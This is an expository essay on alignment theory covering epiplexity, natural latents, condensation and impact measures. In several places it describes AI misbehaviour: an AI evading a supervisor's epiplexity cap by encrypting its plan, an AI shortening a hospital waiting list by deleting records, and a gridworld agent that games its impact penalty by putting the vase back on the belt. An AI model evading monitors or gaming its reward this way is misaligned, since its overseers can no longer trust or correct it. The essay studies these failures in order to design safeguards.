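| 13 | 1101 | 0 | 4 |

We use the digits to determine how long to wait. For example, to list the outputs of the second block, we need to know that at least 12 programs will halt, and the digits 11 are enough to establish this. The total description length is always the same, apart from the bits needed to state k and some fixed instructions. But if x's program halts late, the model takes up most of that length.

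Those digits are the leading digits of the number of programs that halt. If the whole number were thirteen, someone who knew it could run all the programs, wait for thirteen to finish, and conclude that the rest never would. No program can determine this in general. The model of a highly sophisticated string therefore consists largely of information about which programs halt. Two strings of similar sophistication can have almost the same model, even if one encodes a novel and the other a map.

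Leonid Levin replied that such strings do not occur in nature. He proved that no combination of computation and chance is likely to produce much information about which programs halt. The probability of obtaining m bits of such information falls roughly as 2^−m, so the chance of obtaining 50 bits is about one in a quadrillion. According to Vitányi, Kolmogorov had already questioned whether objects that are random in only the negative sense can occur in nature.

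Levin's argument explains why people who study real data need not worry about these strange models, but it also makes sophistication less useful. If the physical world works like a computation with some randomness, every object in it has low sophistication once the tolerance is large enough to absorb the logarithmic terms. By this measure, a hospital has hardly more structure than a sequence of coin tosses, because a program could in principle produce either from a short set of laws and a large amount of random detail.

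### Searching for the best model

Sophistication is uncomputable because its definition contains K(x). As with K, a search can still keep the shortest two-part code found so far, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that this implicitly approaches the best-fitting model. But they also prove that no such gradual procedure can approximate the goodness of fit to any useful precision.

No one can prove that a particular object has a lot of structure, either. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that Chaitin's limit on proofs of complexity also applies to sophistication, because a string with high sophistication must also have high Kolmogorov complexity. On typical machines the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes of information.

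### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues attribute these problems to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They define *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

The definition starts with a fixed universal machine and a time limit T. A model is a program P that can do two things within the limit: calculate the probability of any given data and generate samples with those probabilities. Let X be a random source of data, which in practice usually means a whole dataset. Among all such programs, P* is the one that minimises

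|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its *time-bounded entropy* is the second term for P*.

Suppose a pseudorandom number generator turns a secret 256-bit seed into a million digits. K is low, since the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce the digits. But if the generator is secure, an observer who doesn't have time to search through the seeds can't distinguish the digits from random ones. Finzi and colleagues prove that such an output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

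Adding a time limit to sophistication would not work, because a timed interpreter would again serve as a short model for every string. Epiplexity avoids this by requiring the model to calculate probabilities. To do so, an interpreter would have to add up the weights of all the programs that could have printed the data, which generally takes far too long.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A network's *loss* is the number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data, and it falls as the network learns. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 over a million pieces of data and then stays at 3, the estimate is a million bits. For random data the loss never falls, and for very simple data it falls almost at once, so both give low estimates.

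The simpler estimate isn't a strict bound. The more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the bits needed to specify those samples given the second network's predictions. It takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimates are typically several times higher, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

One experiment trained networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps of an elementary cellular automaton, using three of the 256 possible rules. Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the networks learned the task quickly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, which meant high entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The programs for the three rules are about equally long, so program length would not have revealed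 these differences.

Another experiment trained some networks on records of chess games that gave the moves and then the final position, and others on the same records with the position first. Both versions contain the same information, but predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and with enough computation it gave a higher epiplexity. The networks that saw the position first were later much better at judging which side had the advantage, and about equally good at chess puzzles. In a comparison of datasets, text from the web had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values.

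These results suggest that epiplexity measures something real about learning, but it is not a property of the data alone. It depends on the universal machine and time limit chosen in its definition, and estimates of it also depend on the type of network, the training method, and the order and encoding of the data. For example, encoding images in larger units raised their estimated epiplexity considerably. Finzi and colleagues also find that, in a simplified model with unlimited computing power, epiplexity grows with the amount of data D as D^(1−β), where β describes how fast the loss falls. If β is 0.3, ten times as much data has about five times the epiplexity.

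More computing power usually reveals more structure, but it can also lower the estimate of how much there is. In a further experiment with rule 54, networks that predicted the final state directly learned more about the patterns the rule produces as computation increased. With enough computation, working through the steps one at a time became better, probably because the network could then apply the rule itself, and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly.

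The problem of jumps recurs here even though the definition has no tolerance, because it selects one program and reports that program's length. If a short program and a long one have nearly equal totals, a slight change in the universal machine can change which one is selected. Finzi and colleagues expect sudden drops to be rare for natural data with realistic amounts of computation. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the data people usually work with, and the definition does not guarantee it.

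### Using the split in a safety criterion

Bloem and colleagues doubt that any single split between structure and detail is correct. A digital image of Monet's *Impression, Sunrise* is a compressible object, an image, a painting, a Monet, and that particular painting. Each description gives a reasonable model, and nothing in the file determines which model contains all of the structure and none of the detail. Vitányi's work has a similar ambiguity. Both papers discussed above use the example of astronomical observations modeled by the law of gravity. The paper with Vereshchagin treats the parameters of the observations as detail, while *Meaningful Information* includes them in the model and treats only the measurement errors as detail.

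One can still reject a bad model despite the ambiguity. Bloem and colleagues note that the Monet file would clearly refute the hypothesis that it is a jazz recording. If a model is right, the probability that the data have a randomness deficiency above k bits is less than 2^−k. This holds in any language with self-delimiting programs, because the proof relies only on Kraft's inequality.

A supervisor could use this to monitor an AI. Suppose she has a model of a normal day's log. If someone finds a description of today's log that is 50 bits shorter than the model implies, then either the model is wrong or something has happened with a probability below one in a quadrillion. She has to choose the language before she sees the log, and her choice affects which anomalies she is likely to catch, but it can't make false alarms more common than the bound allows. She also doesn't need to compute K,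 which is uncomputable, because finding any description that short is enough to raise the alarm.

A limit on structure alone would be dangerous. Suppose an AI reassigns the medical records of 100,000 patients at random. The structure, a random reordering of the records, takes very few bits to describe. The detail, which specifies who got whose record, takes about 1.5 million bits. Under a criterion that ignores the detail, this plan would count as simple.

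Epiplexity's time limit need not be arbitrary, because a designer can set it to the supervisors' computing power. But an AI could still evade a cap on epiplexity by encrypting the complicated part of a plan. An encrypted message is entirely random detail to an observer without the key, so the plan would have almost no structure for its supervisors.

To guard against random reorderings and encrypted plans, the criterion would have to limit the detail as well as the model. For an observer with unlimited computing power, their total is about K(x), and limiting that would again forbid the tea. For an observer with limited computing power, the total is often larger.

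## The view that some concepts translate between any two models

Some researchers start from concepts instead of description lengths, and ask which concepts must appear, in some form, in every model that explains a given set of observations. If "the cup is full" is such a concept, a rule about full cups applies to any such model, however the AI encodes the concept.

Nothing guarantees that such concepts exist. The philosopher W. V. Quine popularised the point that two models can make identical predictions but have quite different internal structures. Yet people do understand one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be far too few if they didn't already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. The paper looks for conditions that would guarantee this sort of agreement between models.

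### Natural latents

Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything in two records of the same patient, one from the pharmacy (X₁) and one from the laboratory (X₂). Each record shows the patient's blood group and a random reference number. Alice and Bob each introduce a latent variable, a quantity that isn't one of the observations, to explain why the records agree. Alice wants to be sure she could work out the value of her latent variable from Bob's, whatever model he uses.

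Two properties matter. A latent *mediates* between the records if they are independent given its value, so that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one record from the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

A latent is *redundant* if each record alone determines it. The blood group both mediates and is redundant, which makes it a *natural latent*. The whole pharmacy record also mediates, because once we know it, we can't learn anything more about it from the laboratory's record. But it isn't redundant, since the laboratory's record doesn't contain the pharmacy's reference number. A latent that specifies only whether the blood group is O is redundant but doesn't mediate, because if the patient isn't O, the two records still agree on which other group the patient has.

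The central theorem is that any latent L that mediates determines any latent R that is redundant. Once we know L, the two records are independent, so anything we read off one is independent of anything we read off the other. But we can read R off either record and always get the same answer. R is therefore independent of itself once we know L, which means it can have only one value. The two records always give the same group, but they would disagree half the time if Bob's latent left A and B equally likely.

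The theorem survives small errors. Let m be the number of bits that the records still reveal about each other, on average, when we know L. Let r₁ and r₂ be the average number of bits we still need to specify R after seeing the first or the second record. Then

uncertainty about R given L ≤ m + r₁ + r₂

If we know L, we can learn at most m + r₂ bits about R from the first record. Up to m bits come from what we learn about the second record, and up to r₂ bits come from the part of R that the second record leaves open. After we see the first record, at most r₁ bits of uncertainty about R remain.

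These quantities depend only on probabilities. Writing the blood group in Latin or in a million digits doesn't change them, so there is no translation constant.

If Alice's latent is natural, she now has her guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models fully explain the connection between the records, so Bob's latent mediates. Alice's latent is redundant because it is natural, so Bob's latent determines it. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other.

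The converse also holds, so no other kind of latent gives Alice the guarantee. Bob could use the pharmacy record itself as his latent, and then Alice could work out hers only if the pharmacy record determines it. The same is true of the laboratory record. So each record must determine any latent that translates into every model Bob might have, which is the definition of redundancy. If Alice had included the pharmacy's reference number in her latent, Bob couldn't have recovered it from a latent based on the laboratory record. The proof relies on Bob being free to use a whole record as his latent, and more concepts might translate if we knew that he used only tidy latents.

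For safety, the useful version is the one-sided one, in which the AI's latents only have to mediate and the human concept only has to be redundant. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* suggests letting the AI gather observations that people can't make themselves and then reading the human concept off the AI's latents. The commenter adds that people often care about things that typical sensor observations don't determine. For instance, two hospital cameras may both show a patient nodding without showing whether she understood what she agreed to.

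### Two batches of coin tosses

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and records whether most tosses were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and m = 0.

The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant. The first batch determines it exactly. Someone who has seen only the second batch can usually guess it, but may be wrong if the coin is close to fair, and on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is seriously in doubt only if the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53. That happens 6 per cent of the time, and about one bit of uncertainty remains when it does.

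If we use 0.058 for both batches, then by the theorem someone who knows the bias is missing at most about 0.12 bits of information about the majority. Counting the batches separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. The majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will have about 900 too, and knowing only that both were mostly heads doesn't explain why the counts are so close.

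### When natural latents exist

Most pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. One exists only if we can calculate some quantity from either variable alone, always with the same result, and the variables are independent once we know that quantity.

A little noise is enough to prevent this. Suppose both records state whether the patient has diabetes, yes and no are equally likely, and nothing else connects the records. If nobody makes mistakes, the answer is a natural latent containing one bit. If the laboratory copies the answer wrongly one time in a hundred, every combination of answers can occur, so we can be sure of calculating the same result from either record only if that result is a constant. The largest exactly redundant latent then contains 0 bits, but the smallest latent that exactly mediates still contains about 0.99 bits.

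Information theorists have studied both of these quantities since the 1970s. The first is the common information of Péter Gács and János Körner, and the second is Aaron Wyner's. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) relates them to natural latents and notes that neither generic distributions nor nondegenerate Gaussian ones have an exact natural latent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) concludes that the theory must rely on approximation.

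The approximation is good in the diabetes example. The pharmacy's answer mediates exactly, and only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it remain given the laboratory's record. Any model that explains the connection between the records therefore determines the pharmacy's answer to within 0.08 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to exist to a good approximation wherever many separate parts of a system reveal the same large-scale fact. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and chunks that are far apart are nearly independent given the temperature. A long-running process that conserves some quantity and scrambles everything else can also have a natural latent between its early and late states. Whether "hospital" or "harm" resembles temperature in this respect is an open question that the theorems don't settle.

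### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of the world needs many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with systems of latents.

Suppose an archive is used to answer three questions. Each answer takes 10 bits, of which 4 are common to all three and 6 are specific to that question. The archivist labels every folder with the questions it is relevant to, and a clerk who receives some questions must read every folder labeled with any of them. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to read.

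| Filing system | One question | Two questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A folder for each answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| One compressed file | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| A shared folder and three private ones | 10 | 16 | 22 |

Compression minimizes only the value in the last column. The single file is as short as possible, but the clerk has to read all of it to answer even one question. Condensation requires the lowest possible value in every column at once, and the third system achieves this because it stores the shared information once and labels it correctly.

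In the theory, random variables replace the answers and latents replace the folders. Each latent contributes to a particular set of variables. A narrow latent may rely on the broader ones above it, since anyone who reads it has to read those as well. For any set of variables, the total information in all the latents that contribute to any of them can't be less than the information in the variables themselves. The condensation is perfect if the two amounts are equal for every set.

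By Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem*, good condensations of the same variables largely agree. If two condensations are perfect, the bundle made up of a latent and all the broader latents above it in one determines the corresponding bundle in the other, and vice versa. Agreement on exact natural latents is a special case, in which one shared latent sits above a private one for each variable. If the condensations are imperfect, some information may have ended up in neighbouring latents, so recovering a bundle from the first condensation may require a somewhat larger bundle from the second. The error depends on how far the second departs from the required pattern of independence.

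In 2026, Eisenstat described a stricter type, *almost perfect condensation*, for which the conclusions are easier to state. It has three conditions:

- The model doesn't use too many latents.
- Any sufficiently large share of the variables that a latent contributes to is enough to reconstruct it, up to a small error.
- If we take two collections of latents, each of which includes everything above its members, they share almost no information beyond the latents that belong to both.

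A condensation is also *well separated* if no two of its latents contribute to nearly the same set of variables. The latents of two well-separated, almost perfect condensations should match one to one, with each nearly determining its partner. If only one condensation is well separated, each of its latents should correspond to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent should follow from a small number of latents in the other. Eisenstat says theorems like these are provable, but he explains them only informally.

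His example of a good case uses dice drawn from a bag, each with an unknown bias. Each observation is the sum of one roll of each of two dice. If there are 1,000 dice and every pair is rolled once, each die contributes to 999 sums, and any two dice share only one. With suitable numbers, the biases and a private latent for the remaining detail in each sum together form an almost perfect condensation. Two people who analysed the sums well would both arrive at the individual dice, even though neither had seen a die rolled on its own.

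A random walk is a harder case. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each randomly left or right. Alice records the walker's position at step 500, then near the middle of each half, and so on. The parts of the walk before and after step 500 are independent given the position at that step, so her record fully accounts for the connection between them. But Bob could start at step 480 instead, and his record would account equally well for the connection between the parts before and after that step.

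No entry in Bob's record corresponds exactly to Alice's first entry. From his entry for step 480, he can estimate the position at step 500 with a typical error of about 4.5 steps. If he also has an entry for step 510, further down his list, the error falls to about 2.6. So a few of his latents together roughly determine one of hers. Nothing in the walk makes either choice of cuts the correct one.

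Ordinary scenes may be more like the walk than the dice. Eisenstat considers a picture where one latent gives a tree's position and another gives the shape of a branch. We must be able to recover the tree's position from the points we look at without relying on the branch's shape, which works only if the tree is much larger than the branch. He suspects that the colours at different points of a scene often have no almost perfect condensation, because real scenes contain structure at every size in between.

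### Versions with programs instead of probabilities

Natural latents and condensation avoid translation constants because they use probabilities. However, an agent that gets its probabilities from a simplicity prior needs a description language. Both theories also have versions that use description length directly, and these versions do have translation constants.

In *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and says "One of those, please." The customer and the bartender both predict by Solomonoff's method, and the post explains how they can mean the same kind of drink without exchanging thousands of examples. Each describes the drinks in the bar with a string Λ common to all the drinks and a separate string of details for each drink. Λ mediates if Λ and all the details together form a nearly shortest description of all the drinks. Λ is redundant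 if, for each drink alone, Λ and some string of details form a nearly shortest description of that drink.

The post proves that if the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both conditions, a short program converts one string into the other. The program's length depends on how far the descriptions are from the shortest possible, and on terms that grow with the logarithm of their length. This is in effect a two-part description of many objects at once, and a commenter notes that it resembles sophistication. The commenter also points out that the post doesn't prove that such strings exist, and suggests that running a fixed, fairly long program on random inputs could produce one.

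The proof assumes that the customer and the bartender use the same universal machine. If they don't, the post adds the number of bits needed to simulate one machine on the other to the error. In the earlier example, where the interpreters between the human language H and the AI's language M take 400 and 600 bits, a description that is nearly shortest in H could be 1,000 bits too long in M. That error would matter little for a concept that takes 100,000 bits to specify, but the theorem would guarantee nothing for a concept of 500 bits.

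Condensation has a similar version with strings instead of random variables. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* (2026) describes a simple form, in which a top program produces all the observations using a list of other strings. To score some of the observations, we delete as many strings as we can without affecting those observations, then add up the lengths of what remains. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, a good list would have one string for the concept of a red square, one for each individual square and one for the background.

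This method fails on the earlier sequence of 1,000 tosses with 700 heads. The natural way to divide the description is to put the bias in the top program and each toss in its own string. A string can't be shorter than one bit, so the tosses would take 1,000 bits, while the best description of the whole sequence needs only about 940. Grouping the tosses could save space, but then a clerk who wanted one toss would have to read the whole group. According to the post, Eisenstat has an unpublished solution in which the top program assigns probabilities to the other strings, and each string counts as the negative logarithm of its probability instead of its length. A toss can then count as a fraction of a bit.

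The objectivity theorem is less complete for strings than for random variables. A 2026 sketch proves it for two small arrangements of latents. Eisenstat maintains that almost perfect condensations match one to one in general, but the sketch doesn't prove this claim, which may need a further assumption. Each step that merges two groups of latents adds an error proportional to the logarithm of the strings' length. The logarithm is small, but the proof leaves its constant factor unspecified. Another proposal changes the definition of conditional complexity so that the logarithmic error arises only once, at the end.

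Changing the universal machine harms small questions most, because the interpreter has to go into the top program, which the clerk reads every time. With a 600-bit interpreter, an answer that used to take 10 bits could take 610.

### Dividing up the observations

Both theories assume that the agents have already agreed on how to divide the world into observables. This assumption settles part of what the choice of language settles elsewhere. For example, suppose a hospital records the patient's blood group and the doctor on duty for each of two patients on each of two days.

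| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Group A, Dr Khan | Group A, Dr Lee |
| Ben | Group O, Dr Khan | Group O, Dr Lee |

Suppose the patients' blood groups are independent of each other, and the hospital picks the duty doctor at random every day. Alice and Bob agree on all the probabilities, but the natural latent still depends on how they sort the four records into two observables.

| First observable | Second observable | Natural latent |
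|---|---|---|
| Monday's records | Tuesday's records | The blood groups |
| Ann's records | Ben's records | The duty doctors |
| Ann's on Monday, Ben's on Tuesday | Ann's on Tuesday, Ben's on Monday | The blood groups and the doctors |

All three are exact natural latents. The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob use the same observables, so it doesn't guarantee any translation between the first two. If Alice's model uses blood groups and Bob's uses duty doctors, neither can work out the other's latent at all.

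Treating the four records as separate observables leaves no natural latent, because Ann's record on Monday has nothing in common with Ben's on Tuesday. But condensation finds four latents, one for each patient's blood group and one for each day's doctor, and each contributes to two records. Dividing the data more finely can therefore remove the need to choose between the groupings in the table.

It doesn't remove the dependence entirely, because someone still has to decide what counts as one record. Suppose the staff write "unchanged" on Tuesday instead of repeating the blood group. The records together contain the same information, but Monday's and Tuesday's no longer share the blood group, so condensation now treats it as a private detail of Monday's record. Changing the notation within a single record is harmless because it doesn't alter any probabilities, but notation that refers from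 one record to another can create or destroy a concept.

Proponents have a reasonable answer to this, at least for some concepts. Wentworth and Lorell typically picture observables that are separate in space or time, and different agents can agree on those more easily than on a programming language. The temperature of a gas is the same natural latent for a great many ways of dividing the gas into chunks, so agents don't have to find the right one. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* adds that much of the background knowledge agents rely on may consist of natural latents, which would help them coordinate. But the post calls its assumption that both agents already see the same individual drinks its "most egregious simplification".

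The answer works less well for concepts that only some divisions pick out. Even the bias of a coin is natural when the tosses are divided into large batches but not when they are divided into single tosses, because one toss gives very little evidence about it. One could try many divisions and keep the concepts that come up repeatedly, but that requires a list of divisions to try. Condensation allows another approach, in which the variables can be the questions that people want answered instead of raw observations. The concepts then depend on those questions, which is a sensible basis for a safety criterion as long as the AI condenses the same questions and the people who chose them didn't forget an important one.

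### When predictions agree only approximately

The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice's and Bob's predictions about the observables are identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how their conclusions can fail when the predictions differ.

A sender puts a million random bits into a channel, and a receiver gets a million bits out. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies its input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2^−50. Their predictions differ by about 50 bits of KL divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

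For Alice, the whole input is an almost perfect natural latent, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. An empty latent is just as good for Bob, because he sees no connection to explain. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits. If we accept errors of around one bit, a disagreement of 20 bits is enough to produce this difference.

Although fifty bits is small next to a million, it means that Alice and Bob are extremely confident in opposite beliefs about the channel. One look at the input and output would settle their disagreement. It is not surprising that people who disagree so completely have different concepts. The example rules out a general theorem based on KL divergence, but it doesn't show that agents with similar experience will have incompatible concepts.

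As a partial repair, the post suggests that Alice and Bob each construct a latent by redrawing each variable at random from its distribution given the other variable. The two latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given value of the latent implies about the channel differs between Alice and Bob by only about 100 bits on average. The post proves a similar bound in general, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

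Another remedy is to test a concept on a mixture of the two agents' predictions. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) proves that if a latent stays approximately natural as the mixture's weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. If people could write down the AI's predictions as well as their own, they could look for concepts that pass this test. The input to the channel wouldn't pass, because it stops being redundant once Bob's predictions have substantial weight.

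These remedies matter most if the agents start from simplicity priors defined in different languages, since such priors can differ by far more than 50 bits. Shared observations remove the disagreement only for the kinds of events both agents have seen. A person's concepts and an AI's could therefore translate well on an ordinary day at the hospital but badly in a new kind of emergency.

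## Can an impact limit be independent of how the world is represented?

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI's action changes the world, and a designer can use it as a penalty or a limit. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list. The AI could do this by deleting patients' records or frightening people away. A good impact limit would exclude both plans, even if nobody had thought of them in advance, because both change far more than the task requires.

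The alternative is to list the harms the AI must avoid. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from an online guide to AI alignment, explains that such a list would be long and probably incomplete, because which variables matter, and which changes to them are bad, depends on human values in complicated ways. The list would also fail when the AI gained the ability to affect something its writers had never considered. The hope is that "have few side effects" is a much simpler idea, which an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

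*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that harm can't be completely specified, because it is external to the specification, which can't contain all the information about it. The proof is only a sketch, and its premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. The paper's medical triage example is more persuasive. People who agree on all the medical facts may still disagree about whether it is less harmful to treat one severely injured patient or five moderately injured ones.

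Alexander Turner, who developed one of the best-known impact measures, wanted such measures to be "representation-agnostic". If an AI does the same things with the same effects, the measure should give roughly the same number whatever variables the AI uses to model the world.

### From atoms to quarks

The obvious measure of impact is the number of variables that an action affects. Arbital points out that this measure may work in training and fail later. A weak AI's model of the world has few causal links, so most actions in it leave most of the world unchanged. Once the AI learns enough physics, its model will include some effect of every action on everything. Even a thumb twitch makes a tiny change to the gravitational forces on atoms across the galaxy. Every plan then gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which plan the AI chooses.

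Suppose we instead measure impact by adding up how far each atom moves compared with where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. This measure can fail if the AI changes its ontology, the variables and objects it uses to model the world. If its new model contains quarks and no atoms, the sum has no terms and every plan has an impact of zero. If its new model consists of quantum fields, a badly chosen measure might treat any two outcomes as completely different, and every plan would again get the maximum impact.

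For the sake of argument, Arbital imagines a distance between outcomes that works in every model the AI might adopt. The penalty for a policy π would then be proportional to

E[ distance(outcome of doing nothing, outcome of π) ]

In a model with atoms, this distance would depend on how far the atoms move, and in a model with quarks or fields it would be about the same. Nobody has written down such a distance, and it might still measure the wrong thing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift significantly within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. More accurate physics wouldn't help, because the physics is already correct.

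### Description length as a measure of impact

Description length seems to offer a way around choosing a distance. Let w₀ be a record of the world if the AI does nothing, and w_a a record of the world after it takes action a. We could measure the impact of the action by

K(w_a | w₀)

which is the length of the shortest program that prints w_a when it receives w₀ as input. None of the measures in Naiff and Goel's review has this form, so it serves here only as an illustration. It does have some appeal. Doing nothing scores almost zero, and if people describe the world in the human language H and the AI in its own language M, the earlier interpreters of 400 and 600 bits limit how much the two scores can differ.

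Suppose the record shows whether each of eight billion people is alive, which appointments a hospital has booked, and the coming year's daily readings from 10,000 weather stations. The AI considers three plans. The first is to open a window, which is harmless but eventually changes the weather everywhere because the atmosphere is chaotic. The second is to ask 100,000 patients which of four clinics they prefer and book their appointments there. The third is to kill everyone.

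Any of these plans would disturb the weather. If correcting each of the 3.65 million readings takes about five bits, the weather alone adds about 18.25 million bits. Each patient's choice adds two bits. Marking everyone as dead and clearing the appointment book takes one short instruction, say 500 bits.

| Plan | Score with the weather in the record | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 18.25 million | close to 0 |
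| Book 100,000 appointments | 18.45 million | 200,000 |
| Kill everyone | 18.25 million | 500 |

A limit that allows people to open windows also allows all or nearly all of these plans. This first error can be corrected by using a record in terms closer to people's concerns. Such a record would leave out the exact temperature at every station, which people don't care about.

The other error remains in the last column, where the catastrophe scores 400 times lower than the useful task. Changing the language from H to M shifts a score by at most 600 bits, far too little to reverse the order. The catastrophe has a short description because programs can contain loops, so an instruction to mark everyone as dead is about as long for eight billion people as for eight. Killing one particular person takes a longer description than killing everyone because the program must also specify the victim, which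 takes about 33 bits. If the record listed only particles, the program would first have to define a living person, but it would need that definition for both plans.

This happens in every universal language, since all of them allow loops. A designer could build a language in which mass death has a long description, just as she could build one that puts any finite list of objects in any order. But she would have to name the harms herself, which she was trying to avoid.

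Recording the exact physical state doesn't help either. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, and w₀ gives the state of every particle. A program could run w₀ backwards to the moment of the AI's decision, change the action, and run the world forwards again. The score of any plan is then at most the length of the AI's instructions plus a roughly fixed amount for the laws and the timing. Changes in the weather add nothing to the score, but neither does a war that begins with one short command. This shortcut is not available if the program must finish within a reasonable time, or if the world involves real chance. Every plan's score is then about the length of a list of all the particles it has disturbed, so pouring a cup of tea scores about as badly as starting a war.

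A better choice of language or variables can therefore remove detail that nobody cares about, but it can't make the number of bits in a change correspond to how much the change matters.

### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare probabilities instead of descriptions. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty counts. For a baseline, they imagine that the signal that turns on the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. An AI has a low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X.

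To compare the two, they propose choosing millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a combination of values for all of them, the penalty is

R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

Penalizing changes in probabilities handles chaos better than penalizing description length does. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter whose vote decides an election. The result may depend on the breakfast, but nobody could have predicted in which direction, so the probability of each result hardly changes and the penalty is small.

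The proposal also needs no exact definitions. Armstrong and Levinstein would accept the signal on a particular wire as "the closing figures of the stock exchange", even in worlds where the exchange no longer exists. Like natural latents, the measure depends only on probabilities, so it is the same however the quantities are encoded. It still depends on which quantities the designer chooses, but with billions of them the designer can hope that every powerful plan would change at least one.

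The formula has a technical flaw. Suppose 50 of the quantities behave like fair coins whatever the AI does, and the AI changes a 51st from certainly 0 to certainly 1. Each combination of values has a probability of at most 2^−50, so the penalty is only 2^−50, even though the AI has completely changed one quantity. Comparing the quantities one at a time would fix this. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula might also work, but KL divergence would not, because X is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other, which makes the divergence infinite.

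They also propose a measure that needs no list of quantities. It is the size of the random sample of facts about the future that an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been turned on. An AI that rebuilt the world would leave evidence everywhere, so a small sample would be enough, but the effects of a low-impact AI would soon be indistinguishable from noise. This measure comes closer to being independent of representation, although someone still has to decide what counts as one piece of data.

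The problem of language returns when Armstrong and Levinstein try to make such a cautious AI useful. In their example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid, so they have one AI compute the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each AI has a low impact if the other is off, because the laser would then miss. To let the AIs move around and discover each other, people would have to extend the concept of low impact to situations where both are on. But the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" also fits every case where the other AI is off. This is the grue problem again, and Armstrong and Levinstein say they know of no easy way to exclude such concepts.

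### Relative reachability

Breaking a vase is worse than moving it, partly because nobody can undo the damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore measure how many states of the world an action puts out of reach. Let R(x; s) be how easily the AI can get from state x to state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. If x is the current state and b the baseline, the penalty is

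(1/|S|) Σ max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

where the sum covers all |S| possible states s.

The penalty is an average over states, so it depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is intact or broken, and a door, which is open or shut. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, breaking the vase puts two of the four states out of reach, and so does jamming the door shut, so each action gets a penalty of 1/2.

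Now suppose the model distinguishes 98 arrangements of the broken pieces. The vase has 99 possible conditions, so there are 198 states in all. Jamming the door still rules out half of them, but breaking the vase rules out only the two in which it is intact. The penalty for breaking the vase falls to 1/99, although nothing about the vase or the door has changed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value reaching them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but it would give up some of the independence from human values that made impact measures attractive.

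The choice of baseline causes other errors, which no choice of language would fix. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated them in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the person can't uneat it. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken there, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its measured impact.

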